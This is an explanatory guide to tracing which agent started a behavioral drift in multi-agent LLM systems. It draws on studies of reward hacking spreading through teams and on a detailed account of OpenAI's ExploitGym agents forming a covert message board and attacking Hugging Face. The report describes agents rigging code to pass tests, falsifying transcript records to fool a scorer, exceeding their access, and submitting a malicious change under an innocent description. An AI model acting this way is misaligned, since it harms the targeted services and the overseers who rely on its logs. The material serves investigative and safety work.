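# How to trace which agent started a behavioral drift in a multi-agent system

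## What it means to say that an agent started a drift

A multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on a task together. Each agent is a large language model running in a loop. The model produces text, the surrounding software carries out any action specified in that text, such as running a command or searching the web, and the result goes back to the model. Agents send one another messages, hand over subtasks and edit the same files. Because each agent reads what others have written, a bias, a mistake or a habit of cheating can spread from one agent to the rest. Anyone investigating this afterwards must work out where it began, usually from the system's log alone.

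An agent's *context* is the text the model receives at a given turn: its standing instructions (the system prompt), the task, and the messages and tool results so far. The software clears the context when a session ends or the context fills up, so anything the agent needs later must be saved in a file or database. This saved information is the agent's *memory*, and it is shared memory if several agents can read it.

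*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which six agents worked through a queue of coding tasks on one isolated computer. They could read and write files, message each other privately and keep notes in a memory file. The researchers limited one agent to the messaging tool and gave it a different system prompt, which described an ideology (a love of whales, in one version) and urged the agent to spread it. When the idea spread, the other agents picked it up from messages, discussed it at length and wrote it into their notes. In a second set-up, agents met briefly in a chain and lost their context between sessions, and the idea persisted through the files they had written.

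A *trace* is the linked record of one run of such a system, made up of timed entries, or *spans*, for model calls, tool calls and handoffs between agents. Some traces contain only each agent's name and what it wrote. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, also stored the full input to every step, raw tool results, prompts and the system's code. They point out that a log of outputs shows only the order of events. An investigator can see from it that agent B wrote something after agent A did, but not whether B had read A's words.

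### Drift, onset, carrier and origin

In *Agent Drift*, Rath (2026) introduced that term for a progressive decline in agents' behavior, decisions and coordination over long interactions. Rath's proposed index combines twelve measures, from the wording of outputs to the rate of human intervention, and uses the first 20 interactions as its baseline. The reported figures all come from simulated workflows. An index that broad could help an operator notice a change, but it gives an investigator little to trace, because longer answers from one agent could produce the same drop as clumsier handoffs by another.

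For tracing, *drift* means a lasting change in how often an agent shows one defined behavior, measured against that agent's earlier rate. The behavior has to be specific enough that two readers of the log would recognize it alike, such as "writes code that names specific test inputs" rather than "cuts corners." Each affected agent has its own *onset*, the time at which the drift first shows in that agent. A *carrier* is a message, note, file or tool result through which the behavior passes to an agent. The *origin* is the agent or outside input from which the behavior reached the others. It can be an outside input because the first agent to change may have got the behavior from a web page or a prompt, as the whale enthusiast did. A *shared cause*, such as a new model version or a common prompt, changes several agents at once without the behavior passing between them.

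An agent or program can lie on the path of an error without being at fault. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) describes a run in which agents had to find the two birthplaces of US presidents that are farthest apart. A program returned the right pair, Braintree and Honolulu, but the next agent misread this as Honolulu and Quincy, and the wrong pair ended up in the final answer. An investigator who traced the information to its source would arrive at the program, which had worked correctly. *BLADE* therefore labels separately whether an agent introduced an error, passed on an existing one or repaired it.

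### Four questions in one

"Who started it?" can mean at least four things:

- Which agent showed the behavior first?
- Which agent first passed it on?
- Which step made the outcome unavoidable?
- Who is answerable for it?

The question of which agent started a drift can have several answers, as a hypothetical case shows. An engineer sets up a team of coding agents and instructs them that code counts as accepted if it passes the visible tests. One test is faulty and only rigged code can pass it, but the rules forbid rigging. On Monday, agent A rigs its code anyway, but the run crashes before anyone else can see the result. On Tuesday, agent B does the same without having read anything of A's. B's code goes into the team's shared record, and other agents read it and start rigging their own. On Wednesday, agent C, the only reviewer, approves the whole batch and the system ships it. Agent A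 showed the behavior first, agent B was the first to pass it on, and agent C's approval made the release of rigged code unavoidable. The engineer may be the one responsible, for having written the acceptance rule.

These answers rest on different kinds of evidence. Dates are enough to identify A if the log of the crashed run survives. To identify B, the investigator also has to show that other agents read the code and changed afterwards. The finding about C depends on how the system was built, particularly the lack of a later check. Logs cannot establish whether the engineer is answerable, because that depends on what each person had a duty to foresee. The person who let the faulty test through might be equally answerable.

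In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test and a rule against gaming it. Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record of teammates' work was still empty and they had nobody to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a line, given only to the teams, saying that a submission would be marked as accepted if it passed the tests the agents could see. Lone agents cheated in 30 of 68 cases when they were given this line, while team agents cheated in 4 of 68 when they were not. An investigator who looked only for the first agent to cheat in those teams would have found one but missed that this line was the cause.

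Real incidents are messier than the invented case. In July 2026 OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by an outside evaluation group, follows the attack through a message board that the agents improvised inside a shared store of software packages. Several parties have some claim to have started it:

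- PHASEONE10841, as one agent named itself, founded the main board and apparently prompted the search for Hugging Face credentials.
- Agent 38148c found working credentials and, the next morning, a way to make a Hugging Face server give up its files.
- An agent named CURRENT reproduced the trick and posted the reproduction for all to see.
- MARB051 raised the alert and set up a place on the board to organize the work.
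- People had connected all these agents to one package store and, without intending it, had given many of them tasks that could not be solved.

Founding the board is a doubtful cause of the drift, although it looks like the natural starting point. Other agents had opened a different board about five hours earlier, without PHASEONE10841 knowing, and the agents would very likely have found one another anyway. Another agent might also have found the credentials, since they were exposed on the internet and several agents were looking for them. When many copies of similar models pursue the same goal, which one acts first can be close to an accident, and removing that agent may change little.

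### Two definitions of the decisive step

Most published work on responsibility concerns *failure attribution*, which means identifying the agent and the step responsible for a failed task. This step is called the *decisive step*, and the two main benchmarks define it differently.

Who&When is a collection of 184 annotated failures, which Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, assembled from 127 multi-agent systems. Write Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and Z(τ) = 0 if it succeeds. Suppose agent i makes a mistake at step t. Replace that action with a correct one, leave every earlier step as it was, let the later steps adjust, and call the new run τ′. The mistake is decisive if

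Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

that is, if correcting it turns failure into success. Where several mistakes pass this test, the decisive step is the earliest.

TraceElephant, the benchmark of Chen and colleagues, looks forward from each step instead. Let Ω = 1 stand for success and Ω = 0 for failure. Take the run up to and including step t, and consider every feasible way in which the system could continue from there. The decisive step is the smallest t for which

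Ω = 0 for every feasible continuation.

It is the point after which failure is inevitable.

The following five-step log is built around an example from Chen and colleagues. At step 1, a planner assigns the work. At step 2, a research agent invents a sales figure. At step 3, a writer puts the figure into a draft. At step 4, a verifier instructed to check every figure approves the draft, and at step 5, the system delivers it.

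Under the Who&When definition, the research agent is responsible. Correcting step 2 would have made the run succeed, because the later steps would have used a true figure. Correcting step 4 would also have worked, but step 2 is earlier. Under the TraceElephant definition, the verifier is responsible, because failure became inevitable only at step 4. After steps 2 and 3, the verifier could still have caught the invented figure.

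Both results are useful, because someone may want to reduce inventions by working on the research agent or catch them by working on the verifier. But the TraceElephant answer depends on the system's design as much as on what the agents do. If the verifier were removed from the example and no other agent checked the work, the decisive step would move back to step 2, even though the research agent's behavior hadn't changed.

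Each definition also has a weakness. "Every feasible continuation" is a strict condition for language models because their output varies between attempts. The component that delivers the answer at step 5 might notice the error once in a thousand runs. Read literally, the formula would then place the decisive step near the end of nearly every log. Chen and colleagues avoid this by asking whose job it was to catch the mistake, which is sensible but isn't part of the formula.

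The Who&When definition can fail to identify a decisive step when a run contains several errors. If two research agents each invent a figure, and either figure alone would spoil the report, correcting only one doesn't save it. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) therefore defines a decisive step only for runs that a single correction can rescue. When no single correction is enough, *DCFA* (2026) uses the one that reduces the failure most. Which step counts as decisive also depends on what "let the later steps adjust" means. Zhang and colleagues write that later actions change "to ensure correctness". If that includes fixing unrelated later mistakes, almost any early mistake becomes decisive. If later agents instead carry on as they normally would, many runs have no decisive step.

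In practice, people assign the labels without computing either formula. When several agents had erred, the Who&When annotators were instructed to choose the one with "the most serious mistake", which need not be the earliest. For TraceElephant, three experts labelled the runs independently before discussing them. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is chance), was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) adds a condition that investigators should also adopt, which is to judge a step by the information the agent had at that point. Under this condition, a writer agent that accurately copies a false figure from a trusted agent may not have made a mistake, even though it passed on an error.

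### How a drift differs from a failed task

Both definitions require a single run that ends and is judged a success or failure. A drift happens over many runs, some of which may be judged successes. In Vaid's teams, the software labelled rigged code "accepted" whenever it passed the visible tests, so a tool that examines only failed runs would have missed those cases.

A drift is a change in the rate of a behavior rather than a single event. Suppose an agent has always cheated in 7% of its runs, independently each time. A set of twenty runs will then contain at least one cheat about 77% of the time (1 − 0.93²⁰), even without any drift. The first cheat in a log is therefore weak evidence that a drift has started, and the first agent to cheat in a large team may have been first by chance.

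To test whether an agent started a drift, one asks whether the other agents' rates would have stayed near their old level if its output had never reached them. This differs from the test for a failed task, which is whether the run would have succeeded if a given step had gone differently. The answer for a drift can be a matter of degree. In the invented case, the engineer's sentence might have raised every agent's rate somewhat, and B's code might have raised it much further. A full explanation would then include both the sentence, as a shared cause, and B, as the agent from which the behavior spread.

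Stored memory can lengthen the path by carrying a behavior from one run into another days later. Whether it does depends on what gets written down. Vaid gave agents that had seen an accepted cheat a second problem with an empty record. Within the same conversation, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only its predecessor's notes, 39% cheated if the predecessor had seen an accepted cheat and 32% if its first record had been empty, so the notes carried little of the habit. The memory files in *Mind Viruses* carried much more, but the idea in that case included an instruction to write it down.

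A memory can also change a behavior that it doesn't mention. In *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents*, Dabas, Jeong and colleagues (2026) stored notes about a user's traits, such as impatience or a concern for cost, then gave agents tasks where those traits were irrelevant. The agents' tool settings got worse at rates of 0.38 to 0.83, depending on the model, compared with 0.05 to 0.12 when the notes were neutral. Anyone searching the notes for the bad settings would find nothing, because the notes, which are the carrier here, don't resemble the behavior.

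Some drifts have no first step. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that repeatedly summarizes its own notes. Each rewrite makes a user's mild preference slightly stronger, until the agent acts on a version that the user never expressed and would reject. Correcting any single summary might only delay this result. In such a case, an investigator can identify only the summarizing routine and the period over which the drift built up.

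## Collecting the log and testing whether it is complete

To trace a drift, investigators first gather the records and find out what is missing. If nobody collects an agent's transcript, investigators can't identify that agent as the source, and the behavior will seem to start with a later agent. The most detailed public example is the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack that METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, published in August 2026.

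OpenAI meant to keep the agents in its July tests isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them used the main message board, including the roughly 700 that joined the attack. Most ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and questioned nine of its researchers.

### Two records of the same events

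The investigators worked from a copy of the board and from the agents' transcripts. The agents cut each file into hundreds or thousands of pieces to post it, so the copy held about 1.2 million entries in their message format. Reassembling these entries produced more than 70,000 messages and files. Each of the roughly 1,300 transcripts recorded one agent's actions and written reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of one).

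Neither the board nor the transcripts are enough alone. Anyone could post on the board under any name, and on July 13 one agent admitted to impersonating another by accident. The board also didn't record who had read a message. A transcript shows what its agent read and wrote, but reveals little about agents whose transcripts are missing. For a given message, the investigators therefore searched the transcripts for the action that had posted it and for any other agents that had retrieved it.

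The matching also corrected a misreading. At first the investigators weren't sure that a name on the board always belonged to the same agent, and they thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' joint projects. On the third visit, when they had far more transcripts to match, they learned that it was a name shared by two of the most important agents.

OpenAI copied the board on July 20. By then, agents had held administrator credentials for the package store, which probably would have let them delete or rewrite posts. METR found that agents tried to do this and found no case where one succeeded, but it had no transcripts from the last days before the copy. Investigators should copy shared stores as soon as they suspect a problem, because the agents and the people repairing the system may change them.

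### How the choice of transcripts can mislead

OpenAI supplied about 80 transcripts at the start of the first visit and roughly 200 more later. It had found these 285 or so by searching for "indicators corresponding to intrusion steps", such as Hugging Face's web addresses, the vulnerabilities used and the location of the message board.

A set chosen this way is suitable for investigating what happened to Hugging Face's servers. It is less suitable for finding where the behavior started, because an agent that shaped the behavior early and stopped before the attack may never have mentioned any of those things. Even though the keywords included the board's location, the set lacked most of the relevant activity. Records should therefore be tested even when the method of choosing them seems sensible.

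For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simpler search for every ExploitGym transcript from July 7 to July 13 that contained the board's location followed by "zz", the letters that agents put at the start of their messages. The search returned 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the earlier set. The new rule was easy to check, and it selected agents by their contact with the board instead of their part in the attack.

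This way of finding agents also biases the sample, because every agent found had come into contact with the board, while OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in total. METR reports that over 90% of 533 established board users quickly joined the attack, but we can't tell from that figure how many would have attacked Hugging Face without the board. To estimate the board's effect, an investigator would also need a random sample of agents that never came across it. The date range matters too, because a search that starts on July 7 can't find an origin in June.

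### Testing completeness by tracing messages

The investigators used the board to measure how much was missing from the first 285 transcripts. They drew 100 messages at random, leaving out files, and searched the transcripts for the writer of each. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the search found the writers of only three of those. OpenAI then searched more thoroughly and found the writers of six of the fifteen. It repeated the test on about 300 messages that were clearly about the attack and traced 25% of them. The search missed some writers who were in the transcripts, so the true share was probably somewhat higher. METR puts it at roughly 30%.

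Three out of fifteen is a weak basis for an estimate because its 95% confidence interval runs from about 4% to 48%. For 25% of 300, the interval is about 20% to 30%. The change from three to six reflects a separate problem, which is that a search can overlook a transcript that exists. When a search fails, the investigator can't tell whether this happened or the transcript is missing, so the share of messages traced will tend to understate coverage.

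On the third visit, the investigators again drew 100 messages and had an AI agent search the full set of transcripts. It found the exact action behind 93 of them and the likely writer of six more, but could not identify a writer for the last one.

Most of the six messages were sent during gaps in the transcripts. Some transcripts ended between half an hour and three and a half hours before the message appeared. In other cases the software had reset the agent's container, the isolated computer it worked on, to an earlier state, which erased the latest part of the transcript and of the agent's context but left its messages on the board. In its reasoning, one agent mentioned messages of its own that it didn't remember sending.

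METR concludes that the agents in its final set produced well over 95% of the board's activity, and that the transcripts record a bit over 90% of it. The sample alone doesn't quite support the first figure, since 99 out of 100 is compatible with a true share of about 94.6%. The second figure matters just as much for finding when a drift began, because an agent can be in the set even if the transcripts are missing the hour in which its behavior changed.

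Even 99% coverage wouldn't guarantee that the origin is in the set. The board held about 63,000 messages apart from files, so 1% is about 630 messages. If the agent that started the drift wrote ten messages and its transcript is missing, a random sample of 100 messages has only about a 1.6% chance of including any of the ten. Random sampling measures how much of the total activity the investigator has, and the first agent to do something may account for almost none of it. It makes sense to trace each of the earliest messages as well.

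The test leaves other gaps open:

- **Silent readers.** Tracing writers can't reveal a missing agent that read the board and never posted.
- **Files.** The sample excluded them, although the post that METR rated as the most influential was a bundle of code.
- **Other channels.** Agents also communicated elsewhere in the package store and through outside services. OpenAI estimates that the copied area held at least 95% of the unsanctioned communication within the store, a figure the investigators found plausible but didn't check carefully.

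A completeness test must also start from a record that doesn't depend on the one being tested. The investigators later built a richer collection of messages by noting the most important posts that each agent had written or read, according to its transcript. This collection was better for following influence, but it couldn't have exposed a missing transcript, because an agent without a transcript contributed nothing to the collection.

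### Rebuilding the times

The transcripts gave an approximate start and end for each agent but no times for its actions. OpenAI said it couldn't recover them all with the time and computing power available. The investigators looked for moments when an agent had learned the real time, for example by running a command that prints the date, and estimated the rest by linear interpolation. If entries *a* and *b* in a transcript have the known times t(a) and t(b), the estimate for an entry *k* between them is

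t(k) = t(a) + [(k − a) / (b − a)] × [t(b) − t(a)].

Suppose entry 200 was logged at 10:00 and entry 260 at 10:30. Entry 220 is a third of the way along, so the formula places it at 10:10. But the formula assumes that every step takes the same time. If one command among the first twenty took 20 minutes, and the other steps shared the remaining ten minutes equally, the real time would be about 10:23.

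To test the method, the investigators hid a known time, estimated it from its neighbors and compared the two. Across about 139,000 tests, the median error was about 12 seconds. 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about nine hours.

The method is probably somewhat less accurate than those figures suggest. Known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered stretches where interpolation is easy. It also used only cases with known times on both sides, which excludes the beginnings and ends of transcripts. For those, the investigators had to extrapolate from nearby times or use the transcript's approximate start or end time. As a separate check, OpenAI supplied exact times for 20 actions. The investigators had already located times for ten of them, and these were accurate to within seconds. Their interpolated times for the other ten were accurate to within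 a few minutes. METR still warns that estimates may be off by hours where known times are sparse.

Large timing errors at the beginning of a transcript make it hard to date an onset, since an agent may pick up a behavior soon after it starts. One search turned up a falsified record that seemed to predate the main board. The investigators think this was a mistake caused by a transcript in the wrong order, a bad time estimate or a false match. Anyone who had only sorted the results by date would have named the wrong agent as the first.

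Deciding which of two agents changed first therefore depends on how close each event lies to a known time, not on the average error. The timestamps on the board's entries can help, because no agent can have read a message before it existed.

### When agents falsify the record

At least 96 of the transcripts, about 7%, contain tool records that agents had falsified. In one, a command's recorded output is a different word from the one it should have printed. The agents wanted to deceive an automatic scorer that they wrongly believed would read their transcripts. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests. The search missed some instances, including one by PHASEONE10841, the agent that set up the main board.

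OpenAI's own technical report says that no attempt OpenAI observed "affected the logs that our graders or monitors ultimately see". This is hard to reconcile with the false results that the investigators found in transcripts OpenAI had given them. Both could be true if the graders and monitors used logs other than these transcripts, or if OpenAI meant only attempts to fool the graders and monitors. The investigators' evidence on whether transcripts contain false entries is more specific, since it includes a count and worked examples.

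A tool result in the log may not match what happened, so an investigator should check important results against a source the agent could not control. The investigator can compare a post with the copy of the board, and an action on another company's server with that company's logs. Tamper-evident storage, which shows whether anyone has altered a record after saving it, would not have caught these cases because the results were already false when they entered the transcript.

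### Who started it, on this evidence

The investigation produced several candidates for the first agent, depending on what "first" means. PHASEONE10841 may not have been the first to show the behavior, because agents were using a different board by 17:00 UTC on July 8, and METR dates PHASEONE10841's first message to about 23:00.

OpenAI, however, puts the first post of this period at 16:01. The times may differ because the sources define a post differently. METR reports that PHASEONE10841 discovered it could create entries in the package store about seven hours before it used one to ask other agents for help. That places the discovery at about 16:00, seven hours before 23:00. If OpenAI's 16:01 entry was one of PHASEONE10841's early tests, that agent made the first entry that day but didn't send the first message.

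PHASEONE10841 is a stronger candidate for the first agent to pass the behavior on. Within three hours of its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages on the main board. An agent can be sincere but wrong about where a behavior came from. PHASEONE10841's reasoning gives no hint of this role, because it concluded that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time.

About ten hours after the board opened, a second agent with the same task and a larger budget took over PHASEONE10841's notes. This successor organized much of the research into cheating. It sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly chosen agents had at some point received work that traced back to it. Because the sample is small, the true share could be from about 15% to 49%. It is reasonable to name the successor as the agent that directed the cheating research,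 but it was not a main coordinator of the attack on Hugging Face.

Agent 38148c, which found the way into Hugging Face, made the attack possible but not inevitable, since others were working on the same problem. The investigators are less certain what led 38148c to do this, but they think MARB051 told it to take up the search for credentials. They infer this from a remark in 38148c's reasoning about reporting to "MARB". They added this detail after leaving OpenAI's offices, so they couldn't check it.

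The first agent to do something may not be the one that caused it to spread, as a harmless invention shows most clearly. On the evening of July 9, an agent created a personal mailbox on the board and announced it, but nobody ever wrote to it. About five hours later a different agent created one, apparently independently, and that mailbox was used. The earliest clear case of copying that METR found came some eight hours after that, when an agent inspected a third agent's mailbox and made one like it. Similarly, at least three agents seem to have succeeded in falsifying records before the agent whose version the others adopted, although errors in the reconstructed times might explain that order.

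All of these events followed a rebuild of the package store on July 6, which cleared an older message board. OpenAI's report goes further back and gives several dates that could each count as the beginning:

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| April 20 | First known file that an agent wrote to the package store |
| May 12 | First note in which an agent asked others for help |
| June 17 | First confirmed two-way exchange on a second copy of the store |
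| July 8 | First post after the rebuild |

The May note came from an agent in training that lacked a file it needed. The model behind most of the July activity was in training while agents could use the older board. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI says it believes such communication began as a generalization from training agents to work together using an approved tool. It reviewed one of the training runs that contributed to the model and found that serious forms of unauthorized communication, such as sharing data, became more frequent as training went on.

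If OpenAI is right, the July agents already had the inclination when they started, and their common model was a shared cause. PHASEONE10841 would then have given the agents a meeting place more than a habit. OpenAI's evidence is a trend within one training run, and a comparison with a model trained without such episodes would be stronger evidence. The tasks were probably another shared cause. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

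Records of what people knew and decided help establish who is answerable. An internal team at OpenAI noticed message board activity in late May. On June 27, staff following up a security alert found ExploitGym agents using the package store as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the run didn't have to stop. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the outage in early July did not know how significant the board was. An investigation that collects only agent transcripts would miss this, so the request for records should include alerts, incident tickets and decisions to continue.

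### AI analysts and an unavailable model

The three investigators couldn't read all of the transcripts in six days, because there were more than a thousand of that length. They gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

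One analyst mistakenly left a large amount of data out of an early figure, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The analysts also made a subtler error, often adopting the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When one agent submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under an innocent description, the analyst's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. METR worries that such summaries were too charitable, or made the agents look more impressive and better coordinated than they were.

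The second possibility matters most for finding an origin, because if the summaries overstate how well organized the agents were, the agents that gave orders will look more important than they should. GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the incident, and the investigators say they might not have noticed if it had lied to them, though they saw no specific sign that it had. It would be safer to add a model from another developer and have people read a random sample of transcripts in full, to estimate how much the AI analysts miss.

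OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the main research model after the incident and said that even its own researchers couldn't use it. Nobody could rerun the July agents without PHASEONE10841's first message to see whether a board would have formed anyway, and replaying with a substitute model has its own problems. It is therefore still an inference that the agents would have found one another without that message.

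### Comparing the published accounts

Hugging Face recorded the attack from the target's side. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) quotes its first statement, which attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system". Hugging Face published a fuller reconstruction on July 27, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*. Logs on the attacked servers can show what arrived and when, but the message board and the agents' reasoning were on OpenAI's side. Without them, it would have been very hard to tell which of the hundreds of agents took each action or which agent had learned from which.

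The two companies connected their cases by comparing details that were unlikely to match by chance. On July 20, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them during its own response. It had also found the address of OpenAI's package store and the same outside storage account.

The accounts by METR and OpenAI agree closely on the main times. METR puts the discovery of the credentials at about 9:40 on July 10 and the first successful extraction of files at about 4:40 the next morning, while OpenAI gives 9:41 and 4:38. They differ on how many credentials the agent found, with METR mentioning two working ones and OpenAI 14. OpenAI's technical report tends to identify agents only by the model they ran on, so it is difficult to match a named agent across the two accounts except by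 the time and nature of an event.

These reports are not fully independent, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it appears. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had contributed to Hugging Face's reconstruction. The outside investigators relied on both companies' timelines for some technical details, and OpenAI drew on the investigators' findings for its own report, which METR did not see before publication. Hugging Face also used an AI model for its analysis, though a different one (Z.ai's GLM 5.2), according to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*.

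OpenAI calls the outside inquiry independent, but critics have disputed that. OpenAI set the dates, and it and the investigators agreed on seven questions. Six were close to ones that METR had described in an earlier post, and OpenAI asked for the seventh. None covered how the behavior arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern. The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's systems and had to ask for data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. The investigators state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from the removals they point out. They took no payment apart from the credits, but they acknowledge that they didn't want to deter other companies from inviting outsiders, and that this affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions.

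Because of these restrictions, the report can support a claim about who set up the main board in July, but not about where the agents' readiness to use one came from. The evidence from within the permitted dates improved a great deal, though. After the first visit, the investigators asked for broader data, but OpenAI chose to go ahead with the existing set because assembling more would take too long. It provided the larger set only after the tracing test showed that the first 285 transcripts held a minority of the attack activity.

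## Measuring the behavior and dating its start in each agent

An investigation into a drift often begins with a complaint that is too vague to date, such as "the screening agents have turned against people with career breaks." The investigator has to turn the complaint into a behavior that people or software can count, count it separately for each agent, and find the day each agent's count left its usual range.

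### From a complaint to a count

Suppose a company uses four agents, A, B, C and D, to screen job applications. The investigator might measure the share of applications with a gap of at least six months between jobs that each agent rejects. A share is better than a count because an agent that receives twice as many such applications will reject more of them without having changed. If the system stores each decision in its own field, a short program can calculate the share. Counting only the rejections made because of the gap requires reading the agent's explanations, which for thousands of decisions usually means using another language model as a *judge*.

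Code is the better choice when it can check the rule. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) compared several ways of catching failed runs. A program that recomputed each run's stated total from the tool results caught 60% of the failures and raised no false alarms in 63 healthy runs, though the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 5%. A statistical monitor caught 54% of the failures and wrongly flagged 17% of the healthy runs. In a separate test, a judge running on Gemini 2.5 Flash caught 55% of failures and wrongly flagged 5% of healthy cases. It caught every case of an agent wandering from its goal but only 18% of corrupted-content cases, so a judge's accuracy on one behavior is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

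*Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for cases where the complaint doesn't even suggest a rule. Some of its agents read a sample of traces and propose patterns. Others each test one pattern against every trace and label that pattern confirmed, refuted or inconclusive. An analysis costs about $44 and takes 48 minutes on average. Six engineers given one of its reports raised a spreadsheet agent's success rate from 27% to 57%, compared with 43% for six given a report from a simpler system.

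Those results show that the reports are useful, but they don't measure how many of the confirmed patterns are false. Twelve experts who rated individual findings hardly agreed with one another (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.10). If none of the patterns is real, 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level still have a 64% chance of producing at least one false confirmation. It is safer to test a pattern on traces that weren't used to find it.

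Hua, Coscia and Endert (2026), in *Targeted and Traceable Investigation of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogue*, worked more by hand on a fictional case in which news of a merger leaked from a property company run partly by agents. They turned 23 rounds of dialogue into a graph, picked out a social media agent because it had many connections, and found two suggestive posts it had made in the two weeks before the leak. The posts are a reasonable lead, but a well-connected agent isn't necessarily among the first to change its behavior, and two posts are weak evidence until someone counts how often that agent and the others normally post such things.

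### Checking the labels

Before anyone relies on a judge, people should label a random sample of the same outputs without knowing which agent or date each came from. Comparing the two sets of labels gives the judge's *sensitivity*, the share of true cases it flags, and its *specificity*, the share of other cases it doesn't flag. Mistakes in the human labels distort both figures, as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, so at least two people should label independently. Agreement between two models is a weaker check because both can make the same mistakes. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026) used this kind of check, comparing a small classifier of rule violations with GPT-5.4 on more than 2,000 transcripts.

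Let θ be the true rate of the behavior, q₁ the judge's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. On average the judge then reports the rate

p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

If θ is 2%, q₁ is 0.90 and q₀ is 0.95, the judge reports 6.7%, and most of its flags are false. Solving for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 and that Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply to language models:

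θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With these numbers, the correction gives 0.017 / 0.85, which is again 2%. The division also magnifies any error in p. For the judge that Dubey measured, the denominator is about 0.5, so errors roughly double. The correction also needs a fair number of human labels. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, with a reported rate of 30%, it takes about 200 labels to narrow the confidence interval to a width of less than 0.1.

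### Changes that imitate a drift

A change in the judge can look like a change in the agents. If the true rate stays at 2% but a provider's update lowers the judge's specificity from 0.95 to 0.90, the reported rate rises from 6.7% to 11.6% for every agent at once. An investigator who still has the outputs can avoid this by relabelling the whole period with one fixed version of the judge.

Operators who label outputs as they arrive also need to check whether the judge has changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) does this by having the judge re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. The items never change, so a lasting shift in their scores must come from the judge. With 200 items and one re-scoring for every five new outputs, this method detected a switch between two Gemini models in all 60 test streams on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and a quarter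 as many re-scorings, it detected the switch in only 4 of 60 streams on each dataset.

The mix of cases can also change. Suppose an agent rejects 5% of applicants with gaps who have the required qualification and 30% of those who don't. If 32 of its 40 daily applicants are qualified, it rejects 4 on average. If only 8 are, it rejects 10, even though it treats each group as before. Counting rejections within each group or giving the agent a fixed set of test applications avoids this problem. Counting by group also makes a local change easier to see. In Li's tests, a monitor that pooled all topics never detected a mild fall in quality confined to one topic, but a monitor that counted each topic separately could.

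New kinds of cases can make an unchanged judge less accurate, a problem *PromptOps* (2026) calls judge drift. Lee and colleagues' correction still works when a behavior becomes more common, but it assumes the judge's error rates stay the same. The human-labeled sample should therefore include cases from before and after the suspected change.

### Setting a baseline for each agent

An agent's baseline should come from its own earlier work. When Dubey calibrated a monitor on agents running on a Qwen model and applied it to agents running on a Llama model, the monitor raised false alarms on 75% of healthy runs.

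Repeated runs show how much variation is normal. According to *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a model's wording can differ between identical requests even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make output most repeatable. The rate of a defined behavior can be much steadier. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026), the rate at which agents exceeded their permissions had a standard deviation below 0.02 across four repetitions for every model.

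A baseline taken from the start of a long session may already include the change. *ContextEcho* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) took snapshots of real coding sessions and put unrelated questions to a copy of the agent, so that the questions couldn't affect the session itself. For comparison, it asked the same questions after meaningless text of equal length. In one session tested on 23 models, 17 had moved at least 0.30 points away from their usual assistant style on a scale of 0 to 3, often by the first snapshot. Judges agreed only moderately on the scores (kappa = 0.42), but simple counts of features such as hedging phrases showed the same broad shift.

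Rath's proposed index could miss an early change like this because its baseline is only 20 interactions long. The index is also insensitive to a change in one behavior. It signals drift when it stays below 0.75 for three consecutive windows of 50 interactions, but none of its twelve measures contributes more than 0.10. The index started at about 0.94 in Rath's simulations, so one measure could fall to zero without triggering the signal.

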